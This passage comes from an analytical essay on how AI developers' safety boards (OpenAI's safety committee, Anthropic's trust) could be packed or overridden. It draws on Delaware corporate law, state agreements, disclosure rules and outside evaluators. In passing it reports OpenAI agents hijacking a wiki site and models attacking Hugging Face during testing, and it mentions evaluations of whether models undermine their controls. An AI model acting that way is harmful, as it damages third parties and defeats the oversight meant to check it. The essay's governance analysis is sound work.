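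Delaware's Supreme Court later applied the same reasoning to a change that did not decide who controlled the company. MM Companies belonged to a group that owned just over 7 percent of Liquid Audio, an online music business, and was about to win two of the five board seats. In August 2002 the board added two seats and filled them itself, so MM's directors would be outnumbered five to two instead of three to two. The board feared that two of its members would resign rather than serve with MM's nominees, which would have given MM a two-to-one majority.

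The lower court allowed the expansion because shareholders could still elect the same two people. In *MM Companies, Inc. v. Liquid Audio, Inc*, Holland (2003) reversed that decision for the Supreme Court. The board had acted mainly to reduce the influence of directors whom shareholders were about to elect, and it had no compelling reason to do so. Packing a safety board would be similar, since the unwelcome members would keep their seats but their votes would count for less.

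### A committee abolished at Hollinger

Conrad Black controlled the newspaper publisher Hollinger International through a holding company that had 30.3 percent of Hollinger's shares and 72.8 percent of the votes. In November 2003, after an internal investigation into payments to him and other executives, he agreed to step down as chief executive, repay money and lead a search for a deal that would benefit all shareholders. Instead, he secretly negotiated the sale of his holding company to the Barclay brothers, who wanted one of Hollinger's newspapers, The Daily Telegraph.

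On 20 January 2004 the board formed a committee to respond. Its members were all the directors except Black, his wife and one of his associates. Within days Black used his voting control to change the company's bylaws. The new bylaws abolished the committee and required at least 80 percent of the directors to attend for most board business. Major decisions required every director to attend and agree.

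With eleven directors, an 80 percent quorum meant nine had to be present. Black, his wife and his associate could therefore stop most business by staying away, and Black could block any major decision by himself.

In *Hollinger International v. Black*, Strine (2004) held that Black's new bylaws had no effect because he had adopted them to complete a series of broken promises and breaches of duty. Delaware's statute allowed each of the bylaws, and Strine rejected the company's argument that only the board could abolish a committee it had created. The state's highest court agreed the following year (*Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court in Hollinger Case*, 2005).

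The outcome depended on why the rules were imposed. In Frantz Manufacturing v. EAC Industries (1985), a majority owner had imposed equally strict rules requiring every director to attend and agree before the board could act. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld them because the owner had done nothing wrong and was protecting itself against a board that might dilute its stake.

Judges have also blocked changes to the quorum for shareholder meetings. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Annual Meeting Enjoined Over Quorum Change During Proxy Fight* describes a board that lowered the quorum for a contested election from a majority of shares to one-third. Under the old quorum, opponents could have prevented the meeting by staying away. The Court of Chancery stopped the meeting.

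A plaintiff doesn't always need to prove a bad motive. In 2010 the Delaware Supreme Court struck down bylaws that would have shrunk a board to fewer seats than it had sitting directors, because the bylaws conflicted with state law. A company therefore cannot remove directors by abolishing their seats in its bylaws.

### The test since 2023

The current test comes from a case that the directors won. UIP, a property services company in Washington, had two equal owners who could not agree on whom to elect to its board. One of them, Marion Coster, asked a judge to appoint a custodian with broad powers over the business. The board then sold a one-third stake to a long-serving employee for $41,289.67, which reduced Coster's share from a half to a third and ended the deadlock.

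*Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc.* (Seitz, 2023) upheld the sale. Appointing a custodian could have given UIP's business partners grounds to cancel important contracts, and the board had promised shares to the employee long before the dispute. Coster also kept some influence, because she and either of the other two owners could together outvote the third.

Under the test in that opinion, directors who interfere with a board election, or with a shareholder vote in a contest for control, must show that they faced a real threat to an important corporate interest and that their motives were proper. Their response must go no further than the threat requires, and it cannot deprive shareholders of a vote or coerce them into voting a particular way.

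| Case | Change | Result | Time to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blasius | Board enlarged from 7 to 9 | Void | About seven months after the lawsuit |
| Liquid Audio | Board enlarged from 5 to 7 | Void on appeal | About four and a half months after the lawsuit |
| Hollinger | Stricter quorum and voting rules, and a committee abolished | Void | About five weeks after the change |
| Coster | New shares for an employee | Upheld | About five years after the first lawsuit |

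The test has survived later cases and legislation. Potter Anderson's *2023 Year in Review* reports that the Court of Chancery soon applied it to bylaws that the drug company AIM ImmunoTech had adopted under the threat of a contested election. On appeal in 2024, the Delaware Supreme Court refused to enforce any of the amended bylaws because the board had adopted them to obstruct its challengers.

In March 2025 Delaware's legislature gave more protection to deals involving controlling shareholders, but it left judges free to block measures that prevent a change in who sits on a board. It also limited the records that shareholders can inspect before suing, mostly to formal documents such as minutes. This could make packing harder to detect, because minutes are less likely than a private diary to record that directors wanted to dilute their opponents' influence.

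### Why a safety committee may fall outside the rule

Suppose OpenAI's SSC votes three to two to stop a release, and the Foundation's board then adds two members to the committee who support the release. The Foundation has no shareholders whose voting rights this could weaken, so the Coster test would probably not apply.

A judge would more likely begin with the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors acted on good information, in good faith and for the benefit of their organisation. Unless the plaintiff disproves that, the decision stands if it had any rational purpose. The Foundation could say that the new members brought useful expertise, and that might well be true, as it was of the two directors at Atlas.

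The plaintiff could still try to show that the Foundation's directors had packed the committee to protect the company's revenue, which would breach their duty to pursue OpenAI's mission. But the plaintiff would need evidence of that motive, whereas in a shareholder-voting case the directors have to justify their actions.

Hollinger is more helpful because the court restored a committee's authority. But Black had broken a contract, misled his fellow directors and diverted an opportunity that belonged to the company. A board that openly disagreed with its safety committee about a model's risks would look much less culpable than Black did.

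The closest nonprofit case is *In Re Osteopathic Hospital Association of Delaware* (Terry, 1963), which involved an association that ran a hospital in Wilmington. As Strine recounts, its physician members decided by majority vote whether to admit laymen. The trustees, some of whom were not members, changed the bylaws to make every trustee a full voting member. This took control of the membership away from the physicians, and Delaware's Supreme Court found the change patently unreasonable.

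The hospital was a nonprofit, and the court undid the trustees' packing even though no shareholders were involved. In the lower court, Chancellor Collins Seitz had called it accepted law that an unreasonable bylaw may be void even if it was properly adopted. But the physicians had voting rights at stake, while members of OpenAI's committee have no known right to keep their seats or to stop the board from adding members.

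Anthropic's LTBT is better placed because it elects directors as a stockholder. If Anthropic's board created new seats and filled them in a way that ended the trust's majority, the trustees would have a claim much like Blasius's. The trust's position is weaker against the founders and employees, who can overrule it together. Anthropic disclosed that power before it sold shares to the public, so a judge would be reluctant to call its use unfair. Under Hollinger, a challenge would still be possible if the founders used the power to complete some other breach of duty.

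### Who could bring a case

Stockholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation can sue to enforce its directors' duty to weigh its public purpose, but only if they own enough of the company. The plaintiffs must hold between them at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less.

Many investment funds have therefore been able to sue Anthropic since its listing in November 2026. At OpenAI, only the largest investors can sue, and they may gain from faster releases. Even an eligible stockholder would find such a case hard to win, because the law protects directors who were informed and had no personal interest in a decision, unless nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it.

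A director can ask the Court of Chancery for a quick ruling on whether someone validly joined or left a board. The statute that allows this covers directors and officers but does not mention committee members. If the Foundation removed someone from the SSC but left them on its board, that person would need another basis for a lawsuit.

The Foundation could sue OpenAI's company for ignoring the committee, because it has a contract with the company on the subject. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be suing a company they help to run.

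Hollinger's independent directors could act because, before Black changed the bylaws, the board had given committees authority to litigate and hire advisers. Neither state's published terms specify whether OpenAI's committee can litigate or hire advisers. Without that authority, its members could face the same obstacle as the Ben & Jerry's directors.

Anthropic's trustees can sue as holders of the trust's share. Someone may also need to act against the trustees, for example if they left a board seat empty to help management. According to Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust, the company could enforce the trust's terms, and so could groups of stockholders who had held enough equity for long enough. Members of the public could not, although the trust exists for their benefit.

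OpenAI's mission is also supposed to benefit everyone, but a public official acts for the beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice states that the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". California's attorney general is similarly responsible for charities that hold assets there. Both are elected and can decide that a case is not worth bringing.

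### What California and Delaware could enforce

California has the clearer route to court. Its Attorney General and OpenAI agreed in their MOU that the San Francisco Superior Court would resolve disputes and that neither side could end the agreement without the other's written consent. These clauses make it hard for OpenAI to argue that its commitments were only statements of intent.

The MOU sets no penalty for a breach, however, and it does not void a change that OpenAI makes without notice. The attorney general would have to ask a judge for an order, and the chance of getting one would depend on what OpenAI had done.

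| Change | Does it break the MOU? | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The company releases a model that the committee has halted | Yes | An order to withdraw the model |
| The Foundation narrows the committee's powers without warning California | Yes | An order to give notice, perhaps suspending the change |
| The Foundation gives notice and then narrows the powers | Unclear | Depends on how a judge reads the clause |
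| The committee's new chair also sits on the company's board | Yes | An order to choose another chair |
| The Foundation adds two members who will approve a release | No express term forbids it | None, unless the state proves a breach of the directors' duties |

The third case is unclear because the relevant paragraph of the MOU supports two readings. It provides that the committee "will continue to have" authority to halt releases, then requires advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. OpenAI could argue that it only has to give notice. California could reply that the notice requirement does not cancel the promise in the sentence before it. California has the better reading on the power to halt releases, since otherwise OpenAI could end that power by sending a letter.

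The MOU is weakest against packing, which the last row describes. California would have to rely on the Foundation directors' general duty to advance the mission, so it would find motive as hard to prove as any other plaintiff would.

The attorney general might also try to reopen the restructuring. The state agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and it reserved all its rights. An attempt to reopen the restructuring would be a serious threat if OpenAI had misled the state about the committee. But the restructuring is more than a year old and investors have relied on it, so a judge would probably prefer a narrower order.

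Delaware's published summary doesn't name a court or a remedy, but the state's attorney general could still go to the Court of Chancery, whose judges have the most experience with such disputes. At the extreme, the attorney general could ask the court to revoke the charter of a corporation that has abused its powers. Revoking the Foundation's charter would endanger the nonprofit whose control the state was trying to protect, so the threat is hard to take seriously.

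The states would also need to find out in time. Under the MOU, senior company executives must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available twice a year. If OpenAI changed the SSC without announcing it, California might not hear for three months. The attorney general can hire experts at OpenAI's expense, but only for changes that require 21 days' notice, which don't include changes to the SSC's membership.

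Hollinger shows that a court can hold a trial and rule within about five weeks when the matter is urgent. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing that its safeguards were sufficient. To stop a release on that schedule, an attorney general would almost immediately need an emergency order and enough evidence to justify it.

A later ruling could still help, because OpenAI runs its most advanced models on computers it controls and could obey an order to withdraw one. The order would not undo harm the model had already caused, and it would come too late if someone had stolen a copy.

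### What public rules require

Four sets of public rules bear on safety boards, and none requires a company to get consent before changing one.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Notice | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publication within 30 days of a material change to the company's safety framework | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's |
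| Safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but the law behind it is binding | Updated framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days | Yes |
| US securities disclosure | In force for listed companies | Usually within four business days | Only for some directors' departures |

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must cover the company's internal governance, but the law doesn't require a safety board or protect its members. If a company's framework gives a board certain powers, the company could break the law by ignoring that board. It could avoid a violation by first rewriting the framework and publishing its reasons. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size.

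OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes an internal Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate. Not For Private Gain points out that the newer Frontier Governance Framework does not give the group this role. So OpenAI could apparently weaken the group without departing from the framework it wrote to satisfy the law.

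SB 53 may help more by exposing changes to a safety board. It protects employees responsible for assessing critical safety risks if they report a violation or a catastrophic danger to the attorney general. Such an employee might be protected if they reported that a company had replaced its safety board to release a dangerous model.

The EU's code comes closest to requiring a safety board. Companies that sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to assign someone to oversee how they manage severe risks, and to provide adequate resources for the job. They can assign it to a committee of the board or a suitable independent body. The code lets each company choose the members. When companies update their framework, they have to record what changed and why. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the underlying law up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover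 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

US securities law gives the fastest public notice, but only about certain people and documents. A listed company must report when a director joins or leaves and when it changes its charter or bylaws. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's policies, the company must describe the disagreement. It must also name the committees a new director is expected to join, but it can usually move existing directors between committees without filing a report.

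These rules now apply to Anthropic's directors, but they do not clearly apply to the LTBT's trustees, who are not directors of the company. A material change to the trust agreement would probably require a filing, while replacing a trustee might not.

OpenAI is still private, but Not For Private Gain cites reports that the company plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The paper calls on OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would survive a listing. A listing would bring the company's directors under the disclosure rules. But because the SSC belongs to the Foundation, OpenAI could still add a member to it without filing a report, unless that person also joined the company's board.

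## Would the constraints of 1937 stop an AI developer?

Most of the six constraints that helped to stop Roosevelt are weaker or missing at OpenAI and Anthropic. Roosevelt lost before he had changed anything, because Congress had to agree first and his opponents had more than five months to organise. Lawsuits and disclosure rules mostly apply after a safety board has changed.

| Constraint | In 1937 | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
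|---|---|---|---|
| Separate consent | Both houses of Congress | Weaker: the Foundation's board, most of whose members also govern the company | Stronger against management alone, weaker if founders and employees agree |
| Delay | 168 days from proposal to defeat | Absent for a change of members | Weaker: often slow in practice, but with no known waiting period |
| Publicity | A published bill and open hearings | Weaker: no deadline for announcing a new member | Weaker, though the company must report a change of director within days |
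| Defection by allies | Dozens of Democratic senators | Weaker: a few directors who work closely with management | Untested: several founders or many employees would have to refuse |
| A reply from the body | Chief Justice Hughes's letter | Weaker: members have seldom spoken about their decisions | Weaker: a yearly commentary in a company report |
| Loss of motive | The Court began to uphold the New Deal | Possibly stronger: the company can often fix a model and release it later | Untested: no known decision against management |

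The 168 days run from 5 February to 22 July 1937, counting both dates.

### Eleven directors in place of Congress

The OpenAI Foundation's board has eleven directors, and all but two also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of OpenAI. The two exceptions, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are both on the safety committee. The committee appears to have five members. If so, the other six Foundation directors all sit on the company's board, and they form a majority of the Foundation's board. They could presumably enlarge the committee even if all its members objected.

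A united committee would need only one of those six to take its side. The directors have reason to, because they owe a legal duty to OpenAI's mission. Those on both boards must also take annual training in their separate duties. However, under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General, the company's own chief compliance officer helps provide that training.

But a senator who opposed Roosevelt answered to voters at home, while a director who opposes management has to keep working with the same small group. Some directors also have business interests to consider. Adam D'Angelo, who joined the safety committee in 2024, holds equity in Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. This tie doesn't show how he would vote on a release, but ideally a reviewer would not have it.

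Anthropic's executives have less control over the trust than Roosevelt had over the Court. He could nominate justices, whereas the trustees elect their own successors and only consult the company. The exception is that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Blocking such a move would take a refusal by four of the seven founders or by the employees. Both groups work for the company or helped to found it, so they are less independent of its chief executive than senators were of the president.

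### Staff, investors, officials and the press

Employees have the most immediate power over an AI developer, because it cannot build models without them. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff used that power against the board, threatening to leave in support of the chief executive it had dismissed. Employees might defend a safety board in another dispute, particularly if they thought a model was dangerous. But many own shares, which can lose value when a release is blocked.

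Staff can also tell outsiders about a change that the company has not announced. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), says that whistleblower law in California generally covers employees who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to the press or a private organisation. An employee who learned that OpenAI had packed its committee would therefore be safer telling the attorney general than a journalist. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, whatever the reasons for it, showed that the risk of losing a job is real.

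Investors are less likely to take the committee's side, since they usually gain from faster releases. They also have little formal power to change or protect either safety board. OpenAI's company needs the Foundation's written approval before it creates most kinds of new shares that can vote on directors, and Anthropic's public shareholders normally elect no directors. After a serious accident, investors worried about lawsuits might start to value a cautious board, but too late to affect the release that caused it.

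The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the nearest equivalent to independent senators. Voters elect them, and they gain nothing from OpenAI's sales. Not For Private Gain quotes Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, saying her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI around the start of October 2026 in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. An official who is already investigating a company can ask about its safety committee without waiting for the next scheduled meeting.

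Senators could also vote against the bill, whereas neither attorney general can vote on who joins the committee. California has more power over changes that require 21 days' notice, such as a change to the company's mission. A notice that omits required information does not count as filed, so Bonta could keep the 21 days from starting until OpenAI supplied it. No similar rule covers changes to the committee's membership.

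Newspapers depend on someone telling them what happened. Nolan writes that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed it only after independent researchers did. The researchers could find that incident because it happened on someone else's website, whereas a vote to add two people to a committee would leave no trace outside the company.

### When the board answers back or gives way

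Charles Evans Hughes could reply to Roosevelt because he knew the Court's workload and needed nobody's permission to describe it. Members of OpenAI's committee also know why they have blocked a model, but as directors they have duties of confidentiality, and their reasons may involve trade secrets or dangerous technical details. The public might not know about the committee's two formal delays if Kolter had not testified about them in a lawsuit.

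Anthropic's trustees can comment once a year in a report that the company publishes. Its directors may have a better way to respond publicly, because a listed company must disclose the reason when a director resigns over its policies. But the director has to give up the seat to do this, and if the board is divided, one resignation may give management the result it wanted.

Loss of motive may be a stronger constraint inside a company than it was in Washington. A safety committee often objects to something the company can fix, and OpenAI's committee can demand improvements without blocking a release altogether. Management may prefer working on those improvements for a few weeks to fighting over the committee's membership. This fits Kolter's testimony that the company did not push back against either delay.

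A harder case would be a model with a fault that nobody knows how to fix, or a delay during which a competitor released something better. The company's motive to change the committee would grow each week. The committee could also avoid a fight by asking for less, and outsiders would have no way of knowing that it had. In 1937 people could at least read the Court's rulings and argue about whether the justices had given way.

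### A hypothetical three-to-two vote

In a hypothetical case, a five-member committee at OpenAI votes three to two to block a new model. The company wants to release it, and the other eight Foundation directors, including the two outvoted committee members, agree.

Adding two members who support the release would change the result to 4–3 in its favour. Replacing one opponent with a supporter would make it 3–2. Adding one supporter might be enough if a 3–3 tie does not count as a refusal.

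The Foundation would not have to recruit anyone, since it could choose from the six directors who were not on the committee. Delaware law normally lets a board act without a meeting only if every director consents, so the three opponents could insist on a meeting, but they would lose the vote eight to three. They could not stop the meeting by staying away, because the other eight of the eleven directors would exceed the usual quorum, which is a majority. The bylaws might require several days' notice, but boards can move quickly, as Atlas's did in 1987.

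| Step | Whose consent | Who must be told | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's board adds two members | A majority of its directors | Perhaps Delaware, in advance; no stated notice to California | 1 day |
| The enlarged committee votes 4–3 for release | Four of its seven members | No known duty to tell anyone outside | The same day |
| The company releases the model | Nobody else's | No one, as far as the committee's vote is concerned | 2 days, the gap between OpenAI's safety announcement for GPT-6 Astra and its release |
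| The public learns of the new members | OpenAI decides when to announce them | No deadline | Unknown |

The model could be on sale by Thursday, three days after the committee voted to block it. Roosevelt's opponents had more than 50 times as long. Even if the bylaws required a week's notice and the Foundation spent a month recruiting two outsiders, the process would take less than six weeks.

The main uncertainty is Delaware, where adding two members to reverse a vote might require advance notice. But the published summary gives no minimum period, so a letter on Tuesday morning could be enough. Jennings would then have two days to decide whether to go to court, with little evidence of the directors' motives.

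Customers would see the new model on Thursday without knowing that the committee had first blocked it. California's attorney general might not hear about the block for three months, and would not have to tell the public. OpenAI's company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain calls for that report to describe when and how the committee has used its powers, but the agreement with California does not require this.

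The three outvoted members are the most likely source of earlier publicity. They could resign or make a statement, as most of Axon's ethics board did in 2022. OpenAI's committee has much more formal authority than Axon's advisory board, but its members might also have to rely on embarrassing the company if the Foundation's other directors opposed the committee.

### The same dispute at Anthropic

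Anthropic's trust does not vote on models, so a similar dispute there would begin on the board. In this second hypothetical, all seven seats are filled, the four directors elected by the trust outvote the other three to hold back a release, and management wants to reverse the decision. Replacing one of the four with someone who favors the release would be enough, but it could take from a day to more than a year.

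The slowest way is through the trust. Management might wait a year for several trustees' terms to end and still dislike their successors. The trustees would then have to replace a director, so this could easily take longer than the 1937 court fight.

The founders and employees could overrule the trust sooner. Delaware law normally requires at least ten days' notice of a stockholders' meeting, although stockholders can sometimes act faster by written consent. Persuading thousands of employees to weaken a safety board would probably attract attention, so this is the closest either company comes to a public campaign.

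The unexpected departure of one of the trust's directors would be quickest of all. The board would then be tied, and the chief executive could break the tie under the charter's rules before the listing. Anthropic would have to report the departure within days, so the public would learn about the empty seat much sooner than it might learn about new members of OpenAI's committee. Anthropic would not have to mention the model the board had been arguing about in that report.

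### What outside evaluators could publish

Both companies began to admit outside evaluators in late 2026 to test models and examine safety work from inside the company. Their presence could make changes to the safety boards harder to hide. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit, had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its reports.

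A developer can still remove information from outside assessments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that important evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew roughly what was missing, although they had to trust METR's judgement of it.

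Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. This is a fair objection to Dario Amodei's comparison of METR with a bank regulator, since a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. But METR does not need authority over Anthropic to tell the public what it has found. Anthropic could end the arrangement, but it would have trouble doing so quietly after announcing it publicly.

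OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access. In November, the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly how the conditions limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms.

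| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | A limit on its work or reports |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Works within an agreed training run and agreed access |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence to publish what employees say |
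| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these assignments covers how the Foundation chooses its safety committee, so an evaluator would probably learn of a change only by chance. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. Staff might discuss such a change on Slack, but she said none of the groups could read the company's internal messages there. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

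If an employee did mention it to Apollo Research, Apollo's terms would require its evaluators to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, unless OpenAI had already approved that employee for discussions. The evaluators could publish what the employee told them only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or they established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

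Transluce is the most likely to notice a change, because it deals with the committee directly. The committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can bring it disputes about access or redactions. This arrangement strengthens the committee while its members are independent, because they get information that has not passed through management. It would be much less useful after packing, because the findings and disputes would go to the new majority.

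The restriction on internal models could also prevent Transluce from publishing evidence that supports the committee's decision to block a model, because a blocked model is presumably still internal. If OpenAI then packed the committee and released the model, Transluce might be free to publish, but the public would already be using the model.

The timing of reports is also a problem. OpenAI wants time to fix what evaluators find before they publish it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is reasonable for a security flaw that an attacker could exploit. But Transluce's first pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, while the hypothetical release takes three days.

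METR might see more at Anthropic, where its access is broader, but the company has to report changes of director anyway. METR's reports would be more useful for judging what a new board did. If METR had described a serious danger and the directors then approved the model without explanation, journalists and attorneys general could ask why they had approved it despite that danger. The evaluators at OpenAI could help in the same way, so they are more likely to expose a bad decision than the change of membership behind it.

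### Where the comparison breaks down

The Constitution requires a Supreme Court, and the Court had existed for more than 140 years when Roosevelt tried to enlarge it. Senators in 1937 believed they were defending an independent branch of government. OpenAI's board, by contrast, created its own safety committee in 2024 and replaced most of the members within four months, and hardly anyone thought this improper. Directors who vote to change a committee can easily see this as routine company business, even when their reason is bad.

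The difference has narrowed. Since 2025, OpenAI's committee has also been backed by agreements with two states, and Anthropic described its trust's powers to the public before selling shares. Outsiders have now relied on both bodies. But neither has had time to win the kind of public loyalty that made even some of Roosevelt's supporters uneasy about his plan.

A company also has ways around its safety board that Roosevelt did not have around the Court. He could not keep enforcing the Recovery Act after the justices struck it down, because he needed judges to punish anyone who broke it. An AI developer controls the computers that run its models, so it could release a model despite an order to stop, though at OpenAI this would break the agreement with California. More plausibly, it might call a release a limited test or keep the model for its own researchers. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging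 Face in 2026 during internal testing, so a committee that waited for a release decision would have been too late to prevent the attack, whoever its members were.

Roosevelt refused a compromise of two extra justices partly because he wanted a majority that would last through years of cases. An AI developer may need to win only one board vote, on one model, and could restore the old membership afterwards. A small increase could therefore be enough, and it would be easier to present as routine than a large one.

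Finally, courts can correct their mistakes more easily than a developer can undo a release. In 1937 the Supreme Court abandoned its fourteen-year-old precedent against minimum wages, but withdrawing a model does not reverse an attack it has already helped someone carry out. If a safety board blocks a model by mistake, the company can usually release it a few weeks later, having lost some sales and perhaps its lead over a competitor. Delay did more harm to workers and farmers during the Depression, so the case for a waiting period is stronger when a company wants to change its safety board during a dispute over a release than it was in 1937.

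## When is a company right to change its safety board, and what rules separate repair from packing?

A waiting period would slow useful changes as well as harmful ones. Companies sometimes have good reason to change a safety board, and a rule that treated every change as packing would leave seats empty and mistakes uncorrected.

### Ordinary reasons for a change

The plainest reason for a company to change its safety board is a vacancy. Anthropic's trust had two empty seats for more than a year, and filling them was clearly repair. Another reason is a conflict of interest. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) points out that one conflicted member of a small board can have an outsized effect.

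Missing expertise is harder to judge from outside. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss divides the causes of unsafe decisions into conflict problems, where people see a danger but put money first, and competence problems, where they fail to see the danger. Outside directors with no financial stake help with conflicts, but they may be worse than founders at spotting dangers because they know less about the product.

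A board can also be wrong. It might hold back a model because of a faulty test and then refuse to reconsider. Or it might stop functioning because its votes are permanently tied or its members don't attend.

One way to test a company's stated reason for changing its safety board is to ask whether someone who did not know how the members had voted would still see the defect. An empty seat would pass this test. A complaint that the board lacks commercial judgement is believable only if the company made it before the board blocked anything.

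Many defects can also be fixed without adding or removing voting members. A member with a conflict of interest can abstain, and Schuett and colleagues consider abstention obligatory. A board short of expertise can hire a specialist firm or invite engineers to its meetings, as Microsoft's internal AI ethics committee does with its working groups. Schuett and colleagues also mention giving outside experts a temporary vote on a single issue, but a company could easily use this to pack the board for a single decision. If advice or abstention would solve the problem, a company that adds voting members instead should explain why.

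### The argument for a failsafe

Fried and Reiter make a more ambitious case for keeping the power to change a board. They are concerned with "self-appointed mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can override investors for a social purpose. Their examples are the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit and the trustees of Anthropic's trust.

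Critics usually say that such guardians will do too little, because the company needs investors, partners and staff who want it to grow. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much and harm both the investors and the mission, a risk they call "double trouble". A company can reward directors for increasing profit, but it has no similar measure of benefit to humanity, so it cannot reward guardians for pursuing their mission well. If investors cannot remove them either, nobody can correct guardians who misjudge what the mission requires.

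They find this outcome in both companies where investors could not dismiss the guardians. The directors of Ben & Jerry's tried to end sales in Israeli settlements, and the Israeli licensee gained permanent rights. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, apparently in part over safety, but he returned, and the researchers reportedly most concerned with safety later founded competing companies. During the crisis, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

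Other companies have had powerful guardians for decades. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey, for example, uses its income from the company to support a school, so its trustees want much the same thing as other shareholders. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, may have to block a product that would be profitable but dangerous. Fried and Reiter therefore see little reassurance in Hershey's record.

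They prefer a failsafe like the one Anthropic described in 2023, which let a large majority of stockholders end the trust. They expect that investors would seldom use it, and that using it when humanity was really at risk would bring public criticism or government action. It would mainly affect how the trustees behaved before investors used it. If investors strongly objected to a plan, Fried told Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, "I expect the guardians will back off".

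Fried and Reiter base their argument on two failures and acknowledge that guardians may work tolerably well elsewhere. They also write that they do not know whether permanent guardians at OpenAI are good for society. Their argument is strongest as a warning to investors.

The two failures are also weaker evidence about the mission than they appear. The mission suffered in both because Unilever, in one case, and OpenAI's staff, in the other, overrode the guardians. Guardians with firmer control would probably have got what they wanted, though they might have cost investors even more. The failures instead suggest that it is dangerous to give a board formal powers it cannot use.

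### What a removable board does with its power

Fried regards a board that backs off as a sign that the failsafe works, but for anyone worried about safety, this is the main objection to the failsafe. If the people a board restrains can take away its seats, the board may approve a model it would otherwise have stopped. Nobody would have to change the board, and outsiders would see no sign of pressure.

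*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that this pressure is strong even when nobody can formally dismiss the board. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments under market pressure. According to the chapter, OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from ordinary shareholders, but the bigger threat came from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own part of a company that cannot run without them.

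OpenAI's employees had a lot to lose in November 2023. A sale of their shares that closed three months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. After Altman's dismissal, outside investors began to pull out of buying employees' shares and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. Microsoft also had leverage because it supplied OpenAI's computers. Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

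Weiss similarly argues that whoever supplies a start-up's money, computing power or knowledge can informally influence its outside directors, whatever powers its charter gives them. Even a director who cared only about the public might give in if the company would otherwise fail.

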